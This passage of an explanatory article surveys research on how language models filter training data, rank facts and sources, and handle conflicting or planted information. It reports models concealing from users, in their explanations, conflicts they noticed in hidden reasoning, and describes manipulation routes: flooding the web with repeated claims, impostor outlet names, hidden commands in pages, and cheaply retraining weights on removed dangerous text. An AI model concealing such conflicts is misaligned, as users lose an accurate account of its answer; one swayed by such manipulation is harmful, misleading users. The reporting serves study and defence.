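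They then added junk, either random strings built from 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight letters or extra web documents with their words shuffled. The smallest model did worse with either kind. As models grew, the random strings did less damage and the shuffled documents began to help. At 330 million weights, every dataset with shuffled text beat the original pool after about 11 billion tokens of training, except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. The loss of the model trained on that dataset was still falling when training stopped.

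Shuffling the words in "The capital of France is Paris" breaks the grammar but leaves "France" and "Paris" in the same document, so a model can still learn that they are connected. The benefit didn't extend to the first word of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether shuffled or normal text will follow.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process junk in parts of itself that don't interfere with the rest. They prove a version of this for a much simpler, linear model that can represent r independent patterns. If the data contain k patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₖ, and r is smaller than k, then:

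lowest possible error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ₖ + unavoidable noise

A small model can't fit the weakest patterns, some of which may be useful. Once r reaches k, the model has room for every pattern, and junk does no harm. The proof assumes that good and bad text can be perfectly separated, which isn't true of real web pages, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't establish it for language models.

The training needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text grows quickly with the size of the pool. For a model with 1 billion weights, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the smallest pool, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten passes through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extending these trends to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic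 operations. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

A standard estimate gives the scale of such a run:

operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

Four passes through 240 trillion tokens make 960 trillion training tokens. With that many tokens, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 170 trillion weights.

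The forecast is uncertain. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiments, and the prediction covers only RefinedWeb, not the stricter DCLM-Baseline. Small random samples also contain few duplicates, whereas exact copies made up two-thirds of what the Olmo team had left after applying its rules. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether developers could stop removing copies. The pool predates 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text.

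For now, developers still have good reason to filter. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is limited. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German, found that models train efficiently when developers filter strictly and reuse the surviving text several times. If the forecast proves right, though, developers will eventually lose their main technical reason for discarding dialects and unfashionable subjects. The experiments measured loss on mostly standard English, so they don't show whether speakers of those dialects would get a better model.

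Loss is also a poor guide to truth. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn that error. They argue that such pages are rare, citing a small check in which GPT-5-mini compared web pages with exam answers in four subjects. In astronomy, for example, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The check didn't cover falsehoods planted deliberately and in bulk. A low loss doesn't make a model safe either. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent can improve its predictions just as a chemistry textbook does, so developers who remove dangerous subjects do it for reasons that loss doesn't measure.

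## How does a model learn which information matters?

A model learns which information matters mostly as a side effect of learning to predict text. Filtering determines which pages it trains on, but doesn't mark which sentences on those pages are important. Nobody gives the model a list of important facts either, and a warning about a lethal dose appears in the same form as a football score. Post-training then changes which parts of its knowledge the model includes in its answers.

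### How the loss ranks facts

The pretraining loss averages −log₂ p over the training text, and every token counts equally. So when a model learns a fact, the loss falls by:

reduction in loss = (n / N) × bits saved each time

Here n is the number of times the fact comes up and N is the total number of tokens. Suppose that knowing a fact raises p, the probability given to the correct token, from 0.02 to 0.9, which saves about 5.5 bits each time the fact comes up. Learning a fact that comes up 1,000 times then saves 5,500 bits over the whole text, compared with 5.5 for a fact that comes up once. Training rewards the common fact 1,000 times as much, even if it is a singer's birthday and the rare one is that two medicines are fatal together, because the formula doesn't measure the harm of not knowing a fact.

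Learning a surprising fact reduces a model's loss more each time the fact appears, but this seldom makes up for the fact being rare. A token the model gave a one-in-a-million probability adds about 20 bits to its loss, so learning to predict that token removes at most 20 bits per appearance. Improving the prediction of a common phrase by a tenth of a bit removes 100 bits over 1,000 appearances.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a model can often lower its loss more by predicting a common, generic continuation than by learning a rare fact. If thousands of medicine leaflets recommend a glass of water and one recommends a glass of milk, a model that always predicts "water" is almost never wrong. The usual settings for generating text make this worse because they exclude the least likely tokens, which may include the correct word.

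*Memory Dial* (2026) trained models with an adjustable pressure to memorise. More pressure improved the models' predictions of rare sequences, but they still predicted common sequences better at every setting.

### Why small models forget rare things

A model can also learn something rare and then lose it, because each batch of text adjusts the same weights. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this first in a simplified model that had to learn many tasks at once. They proved that a model with limited room does best by keeping the patterns with the highest utility:

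utility = how often the task appears × how much of its error the pattern explains

For example, a pattern that removes 10 units of error from 1% of the data has a utility of 0.1. A pattern that removes only 0.2 units from 90% of the data has a utility of 0.18, so the model keeps the second pattern first.

They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented puzzles. The puzzles appeared at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare puzzles. The smaller ones learned a little from each example, but updates from ordinary text erased it before the next example arrived.

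To test whether forgetting was responsible, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but varied how they were spaced. One model might see one example in every batch, while another might see 100 at once every 100 batches. Models did worse at the puzzle as the gaps grew longer. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show how much a leading model forgets, because the puzzles were artificial and even the largest model tested was small by current standards.

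If overwriting is the problem, one remedy is to store rare knowledge where training on ordinary text won't change it. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a model with a large bank of extra weights. For each document, the system fetches only the part of the bank related to the document's subject, so training on text about football has little effect on the weights that hold facts about rare diseases.

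### How much a model can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information a model can store, using biographies of invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. Software picked these details at random, so the researchers knew that each person added about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name.

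Models that saw each fact 1,000 times in training stored about 2 bits per weight, across a wide range of sizes. Models that saw each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per weight. At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, or the details of about 294 million invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

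Estimates of how much a model can memorise per weight depend on the test. Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per weight using random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in a different set-up with random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that 7 billion weights are enough for Wikipedia. Across the experiments, however, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

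Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the effect of junk data by filling seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by up to a factor of 20. The junk slowed the learning of useful facts rather than taking up space, since the model had learned almost nothing about the junk people. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm.

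Longer training removed most of the damage from junk in this 2024 result, which weakens it as an argument for filtering. After 1,000 exposures with junk, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without it. Mohri and colleagues found that large models tolerate junk if they train for long enough, and they consider the earlier result consistent with their own.

### Sharing the space between subjects

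In the main experiments on capacity, the models trained only on biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies into ordinary web text, which is closer to what developers do. A model with 70 million weights memorised almost none of the 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of the text or less. Its accuracy began to climb when their share rose above 30%. A model with 410 million weights and four times as many biographies to learn recalled almost nothing at a 30% share, but got 80% of the answers right at 40%.

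Gu and colleagues found that longer training barely helped the smaller model. When biographies made up 20% of its training data, it recalled almost nothing from them even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Whether a model learns a fact therefore depends on both how often the fact appears and what else competes for the model's capacity.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack with whatever is worth most for the room it takes up. General patterns of language go in first because they help predict so many tokens, but each further pattern helps less than the one before. The model starts storing biographical facts only when the next fact is worth more than the next general pattern. A larger model reaches that point because it has room left over, while training on a larger share of biographies gets a model there by making each fact worth more. The change is sudden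 because the facts all appear equally often, so they are worth about the same and the model starts storing a great many of them at once.

Gu and colleagues got models to memorise more people in total by deleting some of the biographies at random, because each remaining biography then came up more often. Their results also cast doubt on the common shortcut of training tiny models to choose a blend of sources, as the Olmo team did. A tiny model may learn nothing from a source that a large one would learn a lot from.

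### Rare knowledge in finished models

These experiments used small models and invented facts. To see whether the pattern holds in models that people use, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated tool checked the references against library databases, and another model judged their relevance. The researchers couldn't see the training data, so they estimated how common a topic was from the number of published works about it. For 16 models of known size, the formula that fitted best was:

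recall quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, and S is the number of published works. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a model with 100 billion weights, the formula gives 0.64 for climate change, which had about 1.2 million works, and 0.18 for preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32.

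When small models hadn't learned the references, they produced common names and titles instead. Qwen3 8B gave a lead author called Smith in all 24 topics. Eight of Llama 3.2 1B's nine political science references were the same 1971 book, listed with different years.

The formula explains about 60% of the variation. The study can't prove that frequency causes the difference, because the researchers didn't vary the training data. One of them co-founded the company behind the checking tool, but his colleagues tested it against human judgements without him. In that test, the tool never passed a fake reference as real.

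The accuracy gap between common and rare topics may be closing in the largest models. Smith and colleagues point out that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size that they tested, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. But each of those scores is based on ten references. Across all 24 topics, the model's scores had almost no correlation with how common the topic was, which Smith and colleagues attribute to a ceiling effect, since most of its references were correct. Comparing the two extreme topics therefore probably overstates the problem for this model.

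### Telling the model where a text came from

Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the harm from junk data simply by putting the same special token in front of every useful biography, much as a developer could put "wikipedia.org" in front of every paragraph from Wikipedia. With 100 exposures, the twentyfold drop in capacity shrank to a twofold one. With 300, capacity matched what the models had achieved in 100 exposures without junk. The training data didn't explain the token, but the details that followed it kept recurring while details in the junk didn't, so training could link the token to text worth learning.

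Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) later tested this on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each page's site name at the top for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The final stage without site names was essential, because a model trained with them throughout did badly when it had to work without them. It scored 28.8 on one science test, compared with 42.7 for a model that had never had site names.

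The labels also let users steer the finished model. When Gao and colleagues put factmonster.com, a trivia site, before the questions, the model scored 60.9 on a test of common sense. With the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, it scored 53.6.

Only detailed labels seem to help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that full web addresses sped up training, while broad topic labels and rough quality ratings did not. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then scored quality in tenths of a point instead of three whole-number grades. These finer scores worked about as well as web addresses. With either one, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. Combining them added no lasting benefit.

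Gao and colleagues conclude from tests with scrambled addresses that labels help mainly by grouping pages from the same site. The model can then learn each site's style without learning which sites are accurate, so the experiments don't show that it learns to trust good sources. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also do harm. In its experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at working out from a short prompt what kind of text they were dealing with.

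### Relevance from one word to the next

While a model answers, it also uses attention to determine which parts of its context are relevant to the next token.

Suppose the context so far is "The flask of acetone began to". At the latest token, the model calculates a list of numbers called a query, which represents the sort of information that would help at that point. For each token in the context, it calculates two more lists: a key, which it compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information the token can pass on. To score a token, the model multiplies the query by that token's key, number by number, then adds up the results and rescales the total.

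A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

attention weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

In a simplified example with three tokens, "acetone" scores 2, "flask" scores 1 and "The" scores 0. Their exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to about 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model blends the three tokens' values in those proportions and passes the result on.

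A large model makes many such calculations in parallel in each layer. Then it adds a token, say "boil", and computes new scores with a new query. "Flask" might now matter more than "acetone". Unlike the weights learned in training, attention weights exist only for the current text.

Standard attention checks every item, as Dennett's robot R2D1 did. This is practical because each score takes only a little arithmetic and attention covers only the context, which is far smaller than everything the model has learned. Training also shapes the calculations that produce queries, keys and values, so what the model treats as relevant still comes from whatever lowered the loss.

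Treating attention weights as an explanation of why a model gave an answer is risky. The weights have to add up to 1, so some of the context receives weight even when none of it is useful. When Fan and colleagues looked at 100 documents with their web addresses attached, a large share of the attention went to the opening "https://", which carries no information about the page. Models trained with only that opening attached did no better than models trained with nothing attached.

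Even a high attention weight may have little effect. If "acetone" has a weight of 0.67 but its value is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the blend, and later layers can cancel out that contribution. In the upper layers, the numbers at each position already contain information from other positions, so attention to "flask" may carry information about acetone. To find out whether a passage caused an answer, a researcher has to change or remove the passage and see whether the answer changes.

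### What people reward

Pretraining favours likely text. Post-training adds people's opinions of whole answers. In a common version, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score so that:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

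Training on human ratings can teach a model to put a rare fact before a common one. Web pages may give acetone's boiling point more often than they warn that its vapour catches fire. If raters prefer answers that open with the fire risk, the model learns to put that first. It also learns what to leave out, since raters may choose a short, clear answer over a complete one.

This method is limited because raters can only reward what they notice. Someone comparing two summaries of a report they haven't read can tell which is easier to follow, but not whether it leaves out the most important exception. Developers can also reward answers automatically, for instance when a program passes its tests, but they rarely have an automatic test for whether a summary kept the right information.

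*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined what models keep when they summarise. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 passages from computing papers, 106 from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts, at lengths from 10 to 200 words. They expected a model short of space to drop the least important information first. For each kind of document, they listed questions, such as what treatment a trial had tested, and measured how much of each answer remained at each summary length.

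When the models summarized medical trials, even 10-word summaries included the subject of the study and the patients' condition, while the study's design and statistical significance mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. How often a topic came up in the abstracts didn't predict its priority. Only 26% of the abstracts discussed side effects, but the summaries of those abstracts consistently included some of that information. Repeated runs gave almost identical priorities, with an average correlation of 0.98.

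Those priorities had little to do with what experts considered important. Eighteen specialists rated the importance of each question in their own field, and the average correlation between their ratings and the models' summaries was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for a random baseline. The models were also poor at describing their own priorities. When asked to rate the same questions, they gave ratings that had an average correlation of 0.33 with their summaries.

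Part of this gap comes from the experts, who often disagreed with each other. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics. The experts rated questions rather than writing summaries, and people may not summarise in the way their ratings suggest. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Because the study looked only at finished models, it can't show whether the models' priorities came from pretraining or from feedback from human raters.

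### When prediction, reward and usefulness disagree

The clearest mismatch was over the statistical results of medical trials. All three physicians gave these results the top rating of 5, and one reason given was that they are the main outcome physicians look for. Models rated them 4.0 when asked, but their importance in the summaries was equivalent to a rating of 2.5.

In a hypothetical trial of a new blood-pressure drug, patients taking it did slightly better than patients on the old drug, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Learning the phrase "reduced blood pressure" helps a model predict text because the phrase appears in thousands of abstracts. The figures that show the uncertainty appear in only one abstract, so learning them hardly lowers the loss. A rater with no medical training may well prefer a summary that says the new drug works better, because it is short and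 clear. The study didn't test what raters prefer, so this last point is a guess.

The uncertainty is the most valuable part of the report for a doctor deciding whether to change a patient's prescription. If she knew about it, she would probably keep the patient on the old drug, whose side effects she knows. A summary that leaves it out may lead her to switch the patient to a drug that is no better.

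## How does a deployed model choose between sources?

A model with web search can use facts that aren't stored in its weights, but it has to choose between pages that conflict with each other or with what it learned in training. If somebody asks for a hotel near Lisbon airport with free parking for under €120 a night, for example, several parties influence the answer before the model starts writing.

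### From a question to an answer

The model first turns the request into a search query, which depends on the user's wording and on habits from training. If a user asks for a hotel with parking near Lisbon airport and the model searches for "best hotels Lisbon airport", the most suitable hotel may never appear in the results.

A search engine then ranks pages by rules that the company running it has chosen. One classic rule gives rare words more weight:

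weight of a word = log₁₀(pages in the index / pages containing the word)

In an index of a million pages, "hotel" might appear on 100,000 and "Portela", an older name for the airport, on 100. The rarer word has a weight of 4 and the more common one a weight of 1, so a page gets a much larger boost for mentioning "Portela". Modern search engines also use many other signals, such as links from other sites and software that matches "car park" with "parking". Site owners know this and write their pages to rank well.

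Only the top search results enter the model's context. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that work through a task with tools. In its set-up, each search returned up to ten results with a title, some text and a web address. The agent could select one or more of them or search again. It could not select a hotel ranked eleventh unless it changed its query.

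The operator (the business that builds a product on the model) can also influence the choice through the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A travel company might instruct the model to favour its partners. Where these parties don't settle the choice, it depends on what the model learned in training, including what it learned about the sources.

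### When a name outweighs the content

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) tested 12 models from six developers for preferences between sources. They gave each model two news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names attached, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. They did the same with research papers and products, and controlled for the order of the options. The larger models had strong, largely similar preferences, while the smaller ones had weaker preferences. A model's direct answer about which outlet it rated higher often didn't predict its choices.

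Some preferences were sensible. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Others were harder to defend. Some models favoured news accounts with fewer followers, and models often treated a source described as "established in" a given year differently from one described by the equivalent age in years.

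Khan and colleagues then tested the models on real articles about 3,855 events, taken from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models still tended to choose articles with those outlets' names, even when the articles came from right-leaning outlets. The models' apparent political preference is therefore partly a preference for particular publishers.

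Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes made the imbalance worse. Prompting worked better in another test, where models chose between Amazon sellers and an instruction to prioritise price raised how often GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. This is probably because the price instruction told the model what to base its choice on, while telling a model not to be biased only rules out one basis for choosing.

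Khan and colleagues didn't find out where the preferences came from. They checked how often outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training datasets, but the frequencies didn't explain the rankings. Fox News often appeared with the phrase but ranked low, while the BBC and CNN appeared with it less often and ranked high.

### Choosing a worse product from a favoured shop

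In a real search, items from different sites also differ in quality, which makes a preference for the site harder to isolate. Song and colleagues ran 12 agent models on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers, using live search results. A separate model, which couldn't see the source, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated every list so that each item appeared once in each position. They then gave each source a score:

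preference score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

Here β is the source's rating, estimated from all the comparisons, with the average source at 0, and ν reflects how often the agent selected both items or neither. With β = 0.5 and ν = 2, the score is about 0.12, so the agent selects items from that source about 12 percentage points more often than items from an average source.

Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three domains. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, which sells a similar range of goods. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

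The next comparison was between items that differed by one requirement, such as two hotels within budget, only one of which had parking. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a source the agent avoided, the agent chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time. When the sources were swapped, the median was 2%, and when both sources were neutral, it was 19%. These percentages exclude comparisons in which the agent selected both items or neither.

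The researchers tested the effect of the name alone by swapping the sources shown on pairs of equally suitable items. A preferred shop's name raised a product's chance of selection by between 19 percentage points (GPT-5.4-nano) and 65 points (Llama 4 Maverick). The effect on hotels and papers was between 2.5 and 24 points. Hiding all web addresses and source names weakened the preferences but didn't remove them, so differences in the results' text probably account for part of the 68% too.

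### Where the preference comes from

Song and colleagues tested two possible causes. The first is that models can learn in training to use a shop's name as a shortcut. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on 5,000 examples in which the right answer was always the better product, whichever shop sold it. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. When it had the better product in only 20%, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time.

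This shows how a preference could arise, though it can't show that commercial models acquired theirs in the same way. It also suggests that training on balanced examples could reduce a preference. The same three models initially chose Amazon over rival shops 54% to 63% of the time. After training on examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time.

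The second possible cause is missing information. If a user sets a maximum price and a search result doesn't show one, an agent may fill the gap with an assumption about the shop. Song and colleagues found agents justifying a choice on the grounds that the shop usually had low prices. They tried three interventions on five models and recorded how often each model chose the preferred shop:

| Model | No intervention | Both products showed the same price | Told the web address has no relation to price | Told the other shop is usually cheap |
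|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Giving the model the price is the most honest remedy, but Qwen3.5 27B still chose its preferred shop 93.6% of the time when it had the price, so missing prices explain little of its preference. The instruction to ignore the address failed, much as "do not be biased" had failed with news. Telling the model that the other shop is cheap worked better for most models, but this counters one assumption with another that may be false, and the operator has to know which shop the model avoids.

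### When a page contradicts what the model has learned

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The researchers then gave the models documents, written by a separate model, that argued for a wrong answer.

When the models answered the questions again with such a document in the context, they usually adopted its answer. Only about a third of their responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning text, which many products hide, but left it out of the explanation for the user.

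The researchers also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a document. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible errors in the documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers are also least likely to notice. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Models graded both the answers and the plausibility of the documents, so the exact rates are less certain than the overall pattern.

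Other studies have produced very different rates. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects several of them and attributes much of the spread to the quality of the false text. In one experiment, where the researchers only swapped one name for another, models kept their learned answer 47% of the time. In another, which used fluent passages written to support the false claim, models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper also cites a test in which highly plausible false text cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks that relied on learned knowledge.

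Models can also make the opposite mistake. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) cites studies in which large models relied too heavily on their weights and rejected what a retrieved document stated. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), context influences models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is unfortunate because changing facts, such as hotel prices, are a main reason to search.

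Researchers have found that some parts of a model's attention mechanism favour the text in its context, while others favour facts learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that these parts can switch roles when the conflict between the two sources changes slightly, so adjusting one of them is an unreliable way to control which source the model uses.

### One passage among thousands

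A model may also overlook a page that is already in its context. In one form of this, called "lost in the middle", a model uses information at the start or end of a long text better than information in between. The original experiments, from 2023, tested models that were much weaker than current ones and had far shorter contexts, so the results are a poor guide to how often this happens today.

The order of sources can affect which one a model chooses, even in a short text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of small tables that disagreed about a fact. They showed each pair in both orders because models tend to favour an option for its position alone. A long context has many more positions and more passages that could influence the answer.

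A developer can shorten the context by having software select only the most relevant passages from a 300-page report. The model then has less to overlook, but the selection now depends on the software's ranking, and the software may discard the one exception that matters.

### Whose instructions come first

AI companies rank instructions more clearly than they rank facts. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, gives the order as platform (OpenAI's own rules), developer (the business building on the model), user and then guideline, with instructions in untrusted data ignored by default.

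OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that its hard rules, now called "root" or "system" level, always take precedence, while lower levels are defaults that people can change. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking for insulting jokes about themselves, but nobody can override the rule against helping to make a bomb. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 18, 2026, revision that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

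Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* directs Claude to generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, though users have some protections that operators can't remove. Instructions in search results and documents have no authority of their own, so Claude should treat them as information. This rule also applies to hostile commands hidden in web pages.

Models learn these rankings in post-training. Fortune (2026) describes how Anthropic has a model critique and revise its own answers against the constitution during training. The ranking becomes a learned tendency in the weights, which is less dependable than a rule in ordinary software, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

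Rules about whose instructions take priority don't determine which web page is right about a hotel's parking. Under the constitution, Claude should treat unreliable websites with "appropriate skepticism", but it has to judge which ones are unreliable. Claude doesn't have to follow an instruction on a hotel's page to recommend the hotel, but it still has to decide whether to believe a claim there that the hotel has the best breakfast in Lisbon.

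### Flooding the web

Someone who wants to influence a model's answers can publish the same claim many times, hoping that several copies will appear together in its context. Schuster and colleagues measured the effect of such repetition. They attributed conflicting details about invented people, buildings and organisations to invented sources, so the models could not rely on learned facts. The models generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

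This preference reversed in every model when the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once. The second copy moved the models' preference by an average of 30 percentage points, even though it came from the same user. Attributing the copies to two different users moved it by 34 points, but putting two users' names above a single table moved it by only 6. The models responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people who supported the claim.

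A prompt that warned against repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning was more effective. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference.

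These figures don't measure how well a propaganda or marketing campaign would work. The researchers put the copies directly into the context, whereas a campaign first has to get them past a search engine's ranking and duplicate removal. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and most were small. Still, the result suggests that a campaign needn't get its claim onto a reputable site if enough of its own pages reach the model. Exact copies are easy to remove, but a campaign can reword each page. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting similar pages without regard to their source could discard real corroboration.

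Impostors could also exploit models by imitating a known outlet's name. Khan and colleagues found that models generally treat a web address or account name that resembles the outlet's name much like the outlet itself.

### When is it reasonable to favour a source?

A source's name is useful evidence when the text alone can't settle a question. Suppose a government register is right 90% of the time and an anonymous user 60% of the time. They give different dates for a building's opening, one of the dates is correct, and nothing else favours either. The odds for the register are:

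(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 6 to 1

The 0.4 is the chance that the user is wrong. A second user who independently agrees with the first multiplies the odds by 0.4 / 0.6, which reduces them to 4 to 1. Outweighing the register would take six independent users, so favouring it is sound in this example. A copy of the first user's post should not change the odds, so switching because of the copy is a mistake.

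The calculation depends on knowing how often each source is right about the subject. Schuster and colleagues recall a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A fixed rule of trusting newspapers over individuals would have wrongly favoured *Pravda*. Lobbyists can also capture an institution, and people it has treated badly may know more about its failings than appears in its own reports. All 13 models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but popularity is only a rough guide to accuracy.

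An agent's preference for a source becomes a bias when it gives the source's name more weight than information it can already see. If one listing offers free parking and a Booking.com listing offers none, Booking.com's name is no reason to choose the second. A traveller might still prefer a site that gives refunds easily, but the agent should then state that reason so that the traveller can disagree. Song and colleagues warn that existing preferences could grow stronger if agents' selections feed back into training. A small hotel that takes bookings only through its own website could then lose guests for reasons unrelated to its rooms.

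## Can a dangerous subject be left out of training, and does it stay out?

In safety filtering, the developer deletes a dangerous subject from a model's training text. Experiments since 2025 show that this can keep the model from learning much about the subject without making it much worse at everything else. But anyone who has the model's weights and a copy of the missing text can later train the model on it. For the fairly small models in these experiments, the computing time for this seems to cost less than 100 US dollars.

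### How a developer removes a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted language models with 6.9 billion weights to know as little as possible that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Deep Ignorance* describes in unusual detail how they tried to do this. Most of them work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

A developer must first define the subject to leave out. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about topics such as virology and laboratory methods. The answers are harmless but overlap with what a weapon maker would study. The set comes with 24,453 scientific papers on those topics, which the researchers used as examples of the subject they wanted to remove (the forget domain). It also comes with 66,360 papers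 on general biology, which they used as examples of everything the model should keep (the retain domain).

Next, software has to find the subject in hundreds of millions of web documents. Running a large AI model over all of them would be slow and expensive, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. A language model extracted specialist terms from 15,231 of the papers, and 6,178 terms went onto a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two blocklisted terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training set without further checks.

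The second stage used a classifier, similar to those that score pages for quality, to estimate how likely each remaining document was to belong to the forget domain. Nearly all its training examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. This helped the classifier recognise the subject outside journals.

The developer then picks a threshold, removes every document that scores above it, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained several filtered models and one unfiltered model, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Even their most elaborate filter used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

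Finally, the developer tests the models on both domains. A successful filter lowers scores on the forget domain and leaves the other scores alone.

### Where to set the threshold

No threshold removes every dangerous document and keeps every harmless one. Developers measure the two kinds of error with precision and recall:

precision = documents on the subject that the filter removes / all documents that it removes

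recall = documents on the subject that the filter removes / all documents on the subject

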